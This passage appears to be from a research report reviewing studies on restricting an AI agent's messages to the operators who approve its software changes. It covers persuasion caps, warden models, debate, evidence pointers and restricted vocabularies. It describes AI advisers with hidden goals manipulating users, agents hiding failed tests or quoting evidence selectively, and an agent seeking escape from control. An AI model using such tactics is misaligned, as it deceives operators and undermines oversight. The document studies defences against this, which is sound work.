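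The cap also did not restrict vocabulary or grammar. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10^165 possible sequences of 55 words. Most are gibberish, but the rest vastly outnumber the 14,400 combinations in the first three fields of the shop's PROPOSE message. The theory of few messages gives no reason to expect a limit this loose to restrain a persuader facing an ideal reasoner. The 4.2 points presumably reflect how ordinary people respond to the amount of text, and they are weak evidence of what would happen if the AI could not argue at all.

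Most of the topics were political, and participants had nothing at stake and no records to check. An operator has a stake in the outcome, has records to check, and usually knows more about the subject. That knowledge may offer only limited protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. The analysts in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's trial usually sided with the agent despite their training.

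An operator also has to act, and what influences actions may differ from what influences opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. Supplying information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign a petition. If a length cap works by removing claims, it may be less effective at preventing bad approvals than at preventing changes of opinion.

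The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that AI can persuade people to act, at least when little is at stake. After a conversation with an AI or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Relative to the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%. The AI made its case with concrete facts about what a donation achieves. No version of the AI had a length cap in this experiment, so how a cap would affect donations is unknown.

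None of these experiments measured *C*, the harm that a restriction does when the agent is honest. The drop in how much participants felt they had learned may be a sign of this harm, because the cap limits useful claims as well as misleading ones.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 project, a follow-up after one month had found that 36 to 42% of the original effect remained.

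This decay gives operators little protection in a single decision, because an approved change goes live long before the persuasion wears off. It matters more when an agent tries to change an operator's general attitude, such as their willingness to grant permissions, because the agent would have to keep renewing the effect.

A field experiment suggests that repetition alone may have little effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared prolonged covert persuasion with one open conversation about the same proposal. The covert campaign would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could be chance, while the single conversation would have changed it by 21 points. Laboratory experiments with one intense conversation may therefore overstate what an AI could achieve through occasional hints during other work. The situation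 of an operator who reads a formal proposal and must decide at once is closer to the single conversation.

### Fewer turns and less personal information

A channel could also allow the agent only one message per decision. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared the persuasive effect of a conversation with that of a single 200-word message. The conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5, a newer model. The single message therefore kept between 66 and 71% of the conversation's effect, about the same share as remained under the cap on length and speed. It is unknown whether using both limits would double the reduction.

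Other studies found no benefit from conversation. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), fixed texts and live exchanges changed opinions to a similar degree. Petrova, in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (2026), describes research in which neither conversations nor customised messages worked better than one basic argument. The results may differ partly because of sample size, since a small study can easily miss a difference of about 3 points. In the large experiments, the conversations also contained far more text than the single messages, so part of their advantage may come from length. If so, limiting an agent to one turn but letting it write a long report would do little to limit its persuasiveness.

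Results on personalisation also conflict, as the *International AI Safety Report* noted. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of giving models information about the participant, including training them on people's demographics and political views. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

The best-known opposing result comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than a human without it. Both the persuader and the information differ between these two conditions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the information.

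Context and the accuracy of personalisation may explain some of the conflicting results. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested charity appeals written by language models. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An agent that misjudges its operator might therefore be less persuasive than one that doesn't personalise at all. Overall, the evidence gives little support for adopting fixed commands mainly to keep operators from revealing personal details. Preventing operators from granting authority by accident is a better reason to adopt them.

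### Structured job interviews

Employers have long faced a similar problem with job candidates, who want a favourable decision, know things the interviewer doesn't, and can use charm as well as information to persuade. Psychologists use the term "impression management" for any attempt, honest or not, to shape how other people see someone. A structured interview leaves less room for it by setting rules for the questions and scoring in advance.

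Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that this works. In *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (2009), Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi found that self-presentation tactics influence ratings particularly strongly in unstructured interviews. Across all the interviews they analysed, impression management had a correlation of 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with job performance.

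*The Structured Employment Interview* (2014), by Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, reported weaker correlations with ratings in structured interviews, at 0.26 for self-promotion and 0.13 for tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as flattery. Peck and Levashina (2017) set these figures side by side in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*. The meta-analyses grouped tactics differently, so the gap between 0.47 and the lower figures only roughly indicates the effect of structure.

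A field study by Chiu and co-authors tested the effect of interview structure more directly, with 151 applicants for real jobs at 25 firms. In more structured interviews, candidates' nonverbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, were less strongly linked to interviewers' evaluations. A text channel doesn't carry these tactics, so the result provides little evidence about restricting words.

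Structure also seems to improve decisions. Levashina and colleagues cite twelve meta-analyses that consistently found structured interviews better than unstructured ones, so structure appears to help employers resist charm without losing accuracy. But this does not mean that a restricted channel would have no drawbacks, because candidates in structured interviews still answer in their own words. Structure mostly constrains the interviewer. Levashina and colleagues examined 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010. In 74% of them, every candidate got the same questions, but only 27% limited prompting and follow-up, and 6% made candidates hold their questions until the end.

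An operator could copy the better-supported parts without restricting the agent's language, for example by asking the same questions about every proposed change and scoring each answer before making a decision. Peck and Levashina also found, in their own analysis of 18 articles, that impression management influenced ratings more when the interviewer gave them than when an observer did. This suggests that companies could have one person question the agent and another approve the change.

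### Warning the user instead

Another defence is to leave the language unrestricted and warn people when an AI seems to be manipulating them. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI model that reads the conversation and sends private advice to the user. The warden cannot block messages, and the user makes the final decision.

The 120 participants each went through four scenarios with an AI adviser. They chose between two job candidates, picked an investment fund, decided which business strategy to present to a board, and granted file permissions to a coding agent. In two of the four scenarios, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker fee. Half the experimental conditions included a warden. Participants made the choice that served the adviser's hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden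 and 30.4% of the time with one.

These advisers were still harmful even though they were instructed to write only two to four sentences at a time. The conversations lasted 9 to 11 turns. In the file scenario, the coding agent sought access to the user's entire home directory through a series of yes-or-no requests. The study had no condition in which participants decided alone, so some of them might have made the bad choice anyway. Still, the results suggest that a cap on message length is a weak defence when the agent has many turns.

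The warden reduced the adviser's success rate by 39 percentage points in the file scenario, 45 in the investment scenario and 38 in the board scenario. The 19-point reduction in the hiring scenario could be due to chance. Giving the adviser the participant's personality scores and knowledge test answers made no significant difference in any scenario, though Wachowiak and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

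Warnings also interfered with honest advisers. When the adviser had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, for example, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. Some of this drop was harmless, because people in the file scenario often offered the agent a few specific files instead of a whole folder.

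These figures are among the few that fit both sides of the break-even formula. With *M* at 35.0 points and *C* at 8.6, a warden reduces the number of bad decisions only if more than about 20% of advisers have a hidden goal. If only 1% do, the bad decisions it prevents must each be more than about 24 times as harmful as those it causes for the warden to reduce total harm. That may well be true for an agent trying to escape control, but it is unlikely for routine software changes.

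Restricting the warden's language would make it less useful. Wachowiak and colleagues ran simulations in which AI models played the users. Manipulative agents succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a fixed risk notice. The simulated users followed advice more closely than real people did, so the difference may not be the same size in practice. In other simulations, manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of cases without a warden and 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the user it protected. A warden as capable as the manipulator lowered this only slightly more, to 10.8%. A company could therefore use a fairly cheap model to monitor a restricted channel when it falls back to plain language and the agent can argue freely again.

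Smith, Eslami and colleagues tested more detailed warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026). Their interface, DISARM, labels manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicks on a reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may work and what hidden aim it may serve. After the AI's third reply, the user sees a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative.

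In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, while those with the labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The experiment tested the whole interface at once, so the opening notice may have caused much of the reduction. The labels also lowered people's opinion of the AI's ethics and, to a lesser extent, their stated intention to follow its advice.

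The labels depended on information that a company would not normally have. At each turn, Smith and colleagues had the AI choose a tactic before writing its reply, and the interface drew its labels from that plan. An agent trying to deceive its operator would have no reason to supply an honest plan. The researchers also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier scored no higher than 0.11 against their labels.

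A restricted channel avoids this difficulty with defining manipulation. The warden saw only the conversation and still helped, perhaps because noticing that something is wrong is easier than naming the exact tactic. The DISARM experiment had no honest AI for comparison, so it could not measure how often people would reject good advice because of a mistaken label.

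## Experiments on removing or shortening AI explanations

The AI could still argue in the experiments on length and speed, but the online shop's message set would prevent this by allowing it to send only a proposed action, a risk level and a test record number. Researchers have tested similar formats, usually to reduce overreliance (following an AI's advice when it is wrong). Experiments where the AI pushed a wrong answer on purpose help to estimate *M*, and those where it made honest mistakes help to estimate *C*.

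### A bare answer against a conversation

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct comparison. In one experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received AI advice on five of them. For the fifth, the researchers chose the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always recommended the wrong answer. Some students could chat with the AI for up to five minutes. Others saw only a single line stating, without giving a reason, that the wrong answer was correct.

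Replacing the conversation with a single line reduced the share of students who were deceived into giving up their correct answer from 42% to 17%. The labels may explain part of this drop, because the single line came from "an experimental AI assistant" while the chat instructions mentioned only "an advisor".

The gap between conversation and bare answers was widest when the AI had earned the students' trust. Among students who learned the correct answer after each question, an AI that had been right four times in a row then misled 67% in conversation but only 25% with a bare answer. An agent that behaves well until the stakes are high would be in a similar position. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row still misled 21% in conversation and 6% with a bare answer. Among students who never learned the correct answers, the AI's record made no significant difference.

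Conversation also had a benefit. When students were confident in their own answers, the AI persuaded them more easily if it was arguing for the truth, but this difference did not appear when it gave only bare answers. On the first question of an experiment without feedback, the AI persuaded 88% of the students it disagreed with when it was right, and 54% when it was wrong. Something in its arguments evidently helped students judge them. However, the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion was flattery, which operators don't need.

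Operators often have no firm view of their own, and the comparison provides little evidence about such cases. When Jones and colleagues chose the questions that students were least sure about, the AI persuaded 79% of the students in one experiment and about 89% in another. It was no more persuasive when it argued for true answers than for false ones. Neither experiment tested an answer without an explanation.

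### Explanations of honest mistakes

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied AI advice that was not meant to mislead. They gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The four groups of 20 people each saw the AI's answers in a different format.

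| Format | AI right: people chose its answer | AI wrong: people found the right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people use its correct answers and notice its mistakes. Without them, the share of mistakes that people corrected was 20 percentage points lower, which is a rough estimate of *C* for a channel that allows only answers. Even with the explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the mistakes.

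Explanations did not help with visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave another 100 people grids of shapes with a missing panel. People working alone solved 24.6% of them, and those with AI help solved between 53.5 and 60.5%, with no significant difference between the formats of help. When the AI was right, people chose its answer 84.2% of the time if they saw its explanation and 75.8% if they saw probabilities. When it was wrong, they found the correct answer 16.2% of the time with explanations and 37.5% with probabilities, a difference just short of statistical significance.

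In a smaller experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy on the puzzles from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made people more confident but not more accurate (48.8%). The results may differ from those on the LSAT because readers can check a written argument step by step, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. Similarly, operators can check a diagnosis only if they understand the system well enough to follow it.

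Other recent results are less favourable to explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's predictions did not change accuracy, although people followed the AI somewhat more often when the explanations were neutral or mildly persuasive. But answers without explanations can also cause overreliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

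These mixed results add to an older debate. The experts' explanations in the LSAT experiment came from a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues. In that study and several others, people working with an AI often did no better than the better of the two alone. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021) for the concern that explanations make people think less. Buçinca and colleagues found that overreliance fell when the interface made people engage with the problem before deciding, a technique called cognitive forcing.

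Researchers have since paid more attention to what explanations contain. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between people's own answers and the AI's by 12%. The AI's stated confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched.

### Length and stated confidence

Long explanations can make an AI's answer seem more reliable without helping people judge whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people estimated how likely an AI's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be correct. Some answers had long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and others had short ones of 24 to 34 words. The briefest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am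 sure".

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were most confident in AI answers with long explanations and least confident in those with none. They also measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text raised their confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers.

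The models' internal probabilities did much better, scoring about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure. The AI's phrases of certainty were unrelated to these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the probabilities, and found that people were better at recognising doubtful answers. People did not answer more questions correctly, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. This may matter less to an operator, who can hold back a doubtful change without knowing what to do instead.

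A confidence level therefore looks like a simple addition to a restricted channel, but these experiments used older models, and showing probabilities did not improve overall accuracy in the LSAT experiment. A misleading agent could also report whatever level would win approval. Software could instead calculate the level from the model's internal probabilities or its past error rate, so that the agent could not simply choose it.

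### Pointers to evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Everyone saw the verdict, a certainty score and two documents they could click to open. One group received nothing else, a second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

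People who saw no explanation used 72.8% of the correct verdicts and 35.5% of the wrong ones. Those who saw an explanation of the verdict used 76.1% and 39.5%, and those who saw an explanation of the uncertainty used 71.4% and 32.1%. These differences could be due to chance. People without explanations also read more of the evidence, with 83% opening every document, compared with 55 to 57% in the other groups.

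Removing explanations may therefore do little harm when operators have good evidence in front of them. Because every group had the evidence, the experiment cannot show how much it helped. The placement of the evidence probably mattered. Warren and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with links to outside sources, people opened any link only 22 to 28% of the time. For this reason, the shop's test records should open beside the proposal.

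People are much easier to mislead when they have not seen the evidence themselves. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an AI assistant began, without warning, to give wrong answers to questions about videos. Accuracy fell to around 20% among people who had not watched the relevant parts.

Evidence can also make people too confident. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants trusted documents more when they contained statistics, even though the participants did not know who had written the documents. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who read retrieved passages were more confident in their wrong judgements than people who read an AI's explanation. A record number could similarly make a test that proves little seem more convincing.

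### Questioning one adviser or hearing two

Research on AI oversight has tested two ways for a person to judge an AI that knows more than they do. In a consultancy, the person questions one AI, which argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In a debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the person decides between them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of these experiments, in which people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The study had 507 participants across all its conditions. Each AI had three turns of up to 100 words and no means of proving its claims. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could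 be due to chance. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve, so the final gap of about 9 percentage points is a fairer measure of debate's advantage than the difference in gains.

In an earlier experiment with more similar baselines, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how accurately people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. When the adviser disagreed with a person's initial belief, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

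Questioning an AI has a clearer use when the AI gives the answer it considers right, as an ordinary assistant does. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Each person got four questions, and the AI's answer was right on three. People were correct 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always following the AI. The reported totals imply that they were correct about 82% of the time when the AI was right and 37.5% of the time (72 of 192 cases) when it was wrong.

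In 40 of those 72 cases, people had caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways. The shop's EVIDENCE message would not allow this questioning, and a newer model might contradict itself less often. In another 20 cases, the AI had supported the right answer during the chat, so the person needed no special skill.

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. They did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. A channel could similarly require evidence for and against each proposal.

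### Quotations checked against a source

An AI cannot invent the wording of a quotation that is checked against its source. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used such quotations in debates and consultancies about science-fiction stories that the AIs could read but the human judges could not. Software marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched text in the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

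The AIs could also argue in their own words, within a limit of 900 words per transcript. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. These figures do not isolate the effect of checking from the rest of the format.

Khan and colleagues tested quotations and arguments separately, using GPT-4 Turbo rather than a person as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments. Adding free text to quotations made it less accurate, because the text helped the side defending the wrong answer. This is the most direct support for restricting messages to quotations, but AI judges have their own biases, and people may respond differently.

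The evidence from people supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In a survey completed by 16 human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) notes that extracts from a text had raised readers' accuracy in earlier work, and found that adding two rounds of human-written arguments to the extracts brought no further improvement. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) found a similar result with one round, when readers had 90 seconds to consult the passage.

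An AI whose quotations are checked can still leave others out. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies. In 74% of those errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence from an adviser that quoted misleading lines and avoided the decisive ones. Only 14% involved a judge trusting the adviser without plausible evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many errors in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues also arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

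In a debate, an AI can quote the lines its opponent left out, and judges were wrong in only 12% of debates. The most common cause of these errors was that the AI defending the right answer chose its quotations poorly. Letting people question the debaters did not improve accuracy, so an operator who hears from two agents may need to ask fewer questions. AI judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive.

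### Which errors the shop's operator would catch

None of these experiments involved people approving software changes. In the table below, "measured" means researchers measured the effect in a different task, and all other effects are inferred. An evidence pointer is a reference to a record that opens beside the proposal, with no argument from the agent.

| Error | Answer only | Evidence pointer | Free explanation | Basis |
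|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deliberately pushes a change that the operator believes is wrong | Usually caught | Usually caught | Caught less often, because the agent can argue | Measured: 83% of students resisted a bare answer and 58% a conversation (Jones and colleagues). Inferred for pointers |
| The agent honestly misdiagnoses the failed payments | Seldom caught | Caught if the record contradicts the diagnosis | Caught more often, because the operator can follow the reasoning | Measured on logic questions: 27.5% with answers only, 47.5% with explanations (Cohen and colleagues). Inferred for pointers |
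| The cited test does not show that failures fell | Missed | Caught if the operator reads the record | Missed if the operator relies on the agent's summary | Inferred. Measured only that most people open evidence placed beside a verdict (Warren and colleagues) |
| Nobody tested the reporting service at month end | Missed | Missed unless a record lists what is untested | Caught if the agent mentions it | Inferred |
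| The agent hides a second test that failed | Missed | Missed unless the operator finds that test | Often missed, even if the operator asks questions | Measured in part: failure to obtain key evidence contributed to 74% of errors with a single adviser (Khan and colleagues). Otherwise inferred |

Two experiments provide rough values for the break-even formula. Moving from a conversation to a bare answer reduced deception by 25 points in Jones and colleagues' experiment (*M*), and removing explanations reduced error recovery on the LSAT by 20 points (*C*). With these values, a channel that allows only answers would reduce bad approvals only if misleading agents caused more than 44% of the bad changes. If they caused 1%, each of their bad changes would have to do about 80 times as much damage as an honest mistake for the restriction to break even. These figures come from different people and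 tasks, and the case for restriction would be much stronger if *C* were closer to its value for the visual puzzles, where explanations did not help.

Evidence pointers might also lower *C*. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people without explanations accepted 3.4 percentage points more wrong verdicts than people who read about the AI's uncertainty, though the true difference could be zero. If *C* were 3.4 and *M* stayed at 25, the break-even share would fall from 44% to 12%. But *M* might not stay at 25, because an agent that can choose its evidence has more ways to deceive than one that can only give an answer.

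The shop could counter selective evidence by giving a second agent access to the same records and one extra message, OBJECT, with a proposal number and an evidence reference. That agent could cite the failed test that the first one had hidden. Khan and colleagues caution that their models tended towards honesty and that debate may not work with deceptive ones. Two copies of the same model might also share a blind spot or a hidden aim. Neither agent could cite a month-end test that nobody had run, so warning about the missing test would require its own message, such as NOT TESTED, or the plain-language fallback.

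## Experiments on working with a small vocabulary

Adding messages such as NOT TESTED would let the shop's agent report more, but operators would have more messages to learn and choose between. In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring how well people work with few words. Computers could then process only a narrow range of sentences, and engineers needed to know whether users would accept this limit. Today's language models understand almost any wording, but they can give worse answers when they have to use a fixed format.

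### Two-person teams

From 1970, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis directed a research programme at Johns Hopkins University on how people communicate while solving problems together. According to Chapanis and Overbey (1974), its first experiment compared pairs who typed, wrote by hand, spoke or communicated without restriction. *Studies in interactive communication. II* describes the problems as realistic ones for which a computer could be useful.

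Kelly and Chapanis then limited the words that pairs could use, and the group concluded that people can adapt to a restricted vocabulary. *Word usage in interactive dialog with restricted and unrestricted vocabularies* (Michaelis, Chapanis and colleagues, 1977) examined which words the participants had chosen. These had little in common with the most frequent words in two well-known word lists. Participants' choices also differed greatly, even under the tightest limits, so the set of words that nearly all of them used was surprisingly small. Tightening the limit mostly removed less common words and had no appreciable effect on the use of common ones. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that a small vocabulary can work if designers tailor it to the task.

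A general list of simple English words would therefore suit the shop poorly, because its operators need "timeout" and "rollback" more than "house". A designer also couldn't get a good list by watching one experienced operator, because the next operator may rely on different words. Designers of written controlled languages have to make similar choices.

Ordinary words can also be ambiguous in a short message. In *Words, Words, Words*, Chapanis describes an instruction telling a paint shop to put one finish all over a device, and adding that the device "may have" another finish on areas marked with an X. A small survey found four interpretations of the instruction. The word APPROVE is similarly ambiguous because it does not settle whether the agent may retry an approved change that fails halfway, so the designer has to write that rule elsewhere.

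It is less clear how much practice helps. Krueger (1977), in *Conferencing and Teleconferencing in Three Communication Modes*, reports that two earlier studies in the programme, including Kelly's 1975 thesis on limited vocabulary, found practically no learning effects. Krueger suspected this was because each day brought a new type of problem. When 27 groups of two to four students worked on similar problems for three days, they needed fewer words as the days went on. These groups could use any words they liked, so people who repeat a task seem to become briefer without being forced to.

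### A restricted grammar

A grammar rule is harder to get used to than a word list, because people have to rebuild their sentences instead of just swapping words. For *The effects of a system-imposed grammatical restriction on interactive natural language dialogue*, Hendler and Michaelis (1984) randomly assigned 24 people to 12 two-person teams. The members of each team solved three problems by typing messages to each other. Six teams could write as they liked, while the other six could send only sentences that fit a highly restricted grammar.

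The restricted teams took 30.6 minutes per problem, compared with 21.5 for the others. They also wrote shorter sentences, averaging 9.1 words instead of 14.1. The two groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of their solutions.

Most of the delay came in the first session, when the restricted teams needed 46.3 minutes and the unrestricted teams 25.3. The reported averages imply that over the second and third sessions the restricted teams took about 22.7 minutes and the unrestricted teams about 19.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Attempts to send ungrammatical messages fell from 9.3 per team in the first session to 3.8 in the second and 2.8 in the third.

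If the same pattern held at the online shop, a new operator would be slow for about an hour and then lose a few minutes per problem. These delays would matter little for a permanent team but more for a company that rotates people through the job. The result on accuracy is weaker than it looks because, with only six teams in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. Even a small rise would matter if misleading agents are rare.

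The partners in these teams also wanted the same solution, and neither gained anything by misleading the other. The experiments therefore provide no estimate of *M*, but they suggest that two people who both want to be understood will find ways to convey important information with a small vocabulary. An honest AI agent might do the same, but operators could not assume that a dishonest one would.

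### Teaching people a program's wording

An operator who addresses a program has no partner to help with the wording and has to learn it from the program. In *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, Zoltan-Ford (1991) compared two ways of teaching the wording to 48 adults from businesses around Baltimore, none experienced with computers. They worked through 30 memos by telling an inventory program to add products, change records or look up stock. Half typed and half spoke. They did not know that an experimenter in the background read or heard every request and entered the matching command.

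For half of the participants, the experimenter carried out any request, however they worded it. The other half got results only if they used the program's own wording, and nobody had told them about this rule beforehand. Any other wording produced an error message that repeated the acceptable phrases, such as "Enter, change or display product?" The program's style also varied. In the terse version, a correct request was "display product", while the conversational version required a full sentence such as "I want to display a product".

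| Program's style | Other wordings | Matching requests, memos 1–10 | Memos 11–20 | Memos 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | rejected | 8.2 of 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Conversational | rejected | 6.5 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Terse | accepted | 4.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Conversational | accepted | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The table counts only the first request for each memo. Overall, about 90% of first requests matched the program's wording when it rejected everything else, compared with 35% when people could only pick up the wording by imitation. People with free wording still came fairly close. About 78% of their requests contained the right verb, and most mismatches came from extra words like "please", missing words, or small changes such as "I would like to" for "I want to". Unfamiliar vocabulary ("retrieve an item" instead of "display a product") made no difference.

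People whose wording the program restricted sent an average of 10.5 faulty messages each, mostly early on. Those who had to write full sentences made nearly three times as many false starts as those who used the terse form, which favours bare commands over a channel that imitates polite English but accepts only certain sentences. Restricted participants also tended to split a change into two messages, naming the record first and waiting for the program to ask what to change. Limiting wording can therefore add turns, so a designer who also wants to limit turns would have to allow for that.

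Participants with restricted wording told Zoltan-Ford that they had not felt hampered. However, their satisfaction with computers did not change after the session, while that of participants with free wording rose. All the tasks were routine, and the program had a command for each. Nobody had to report a fault that the vocabulary did not cover, as operators may need to do in an emergency.

People also imitated the length of the program's messages. Those who saw conversational output wrote messages about 60% longer than those who saw terse output. If the shop restricted only its agent, its operators would probably write more briefly too, and might give away less about themselves. In the experiment with speech, people who spoke looked up nearly twice as many records on the last 20 memos as people who typed, although the tasks did not require it. Interviews suggested that they checked more because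 speaking took less effort. An operator who can call up a test record with one key may likewise check more often than one who has to type a command.

### Pronouns, readbacks and forms

*Natural Language as an Interface Style* (Long, 1994) reviews several experiments that varied only how the computer responded. In one, Brennan and Ohaeri compared clipped messages, full sentences, and full sentences in which the computer called itself "I". When the computer used "I", people addressed it as "you" twice as often, wrote more words, made more indirect requests and took longer over the task. They did not think it was more intelligent. Banning the first person would therefore be a simple way to make an exchange less social, and a company could do this without adopting a message set. The ban's effect on manipulation is untested, but it might help, because flattery and guilt both seem to depend on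 a social relationship.

Long also describes an experiment by Slator and co-authors in which people asked for graphs in ordinary language. Those who saw the formal command that matched each request soon switched to the command syntax and made significantly fewer ambiguous requests than the others. The shop's CONFIRM message could have the same effect if operators were allowed to type freely and the channel showed them the fixed command matched to their text. That would help reduce ambiguity and accidental grants of authority without requiring anyone to memorise commands.

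Forms can also reduce slips in speech. In a study by Oviatt that Long reviews, people either filled in fields in a set order or expressed the same request however they wished. Long reports that the more structured format could eliminate about 70% of hesitations and self-corrections. Longer utterances contained more of them, but the form helped even after Oviatt controlled for length.

### Restricted language compared with menus and free wording

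A restricted language still gives people more freedom than a list of options. *Impact of a Restricted Natural Language Interface on Ease of Learning* (Napier, Lane and colleagues, 1989) compared Lotus HAL, which accepted a limited form of English, with Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet program operated through menus. According to Long, significantly more HAL users solved the problems, they were more satisfied, and their lead grew with experience.

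Advocates of restricted channels should be careful with this result, because the shop's ten messages with typed fields are more like the menus than like HAL. HAL also used context to interpret commands, so one instruction could replace several detailed steps. Napier and colleagues advised caution about applying the findings to harder problems, experienced users or programs other than spreadsheets.

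*Do We Need Natural Language?* (Mu and Sarkar, 2019) compared restricted with free wording in a game about coloured blocks. The player sees the blocks and a goal, and types a command. The computer, which knows no words at first, lists the results the command might mean. The player scrolls to the right one, and the computer learns from that choice. Sixteen students and recent graduates played 27 levels. Eight could use any language, and the other eight had 11 words: "all", "except", "leftmost", "rightmost", "add", "remove", "to" and four colours.

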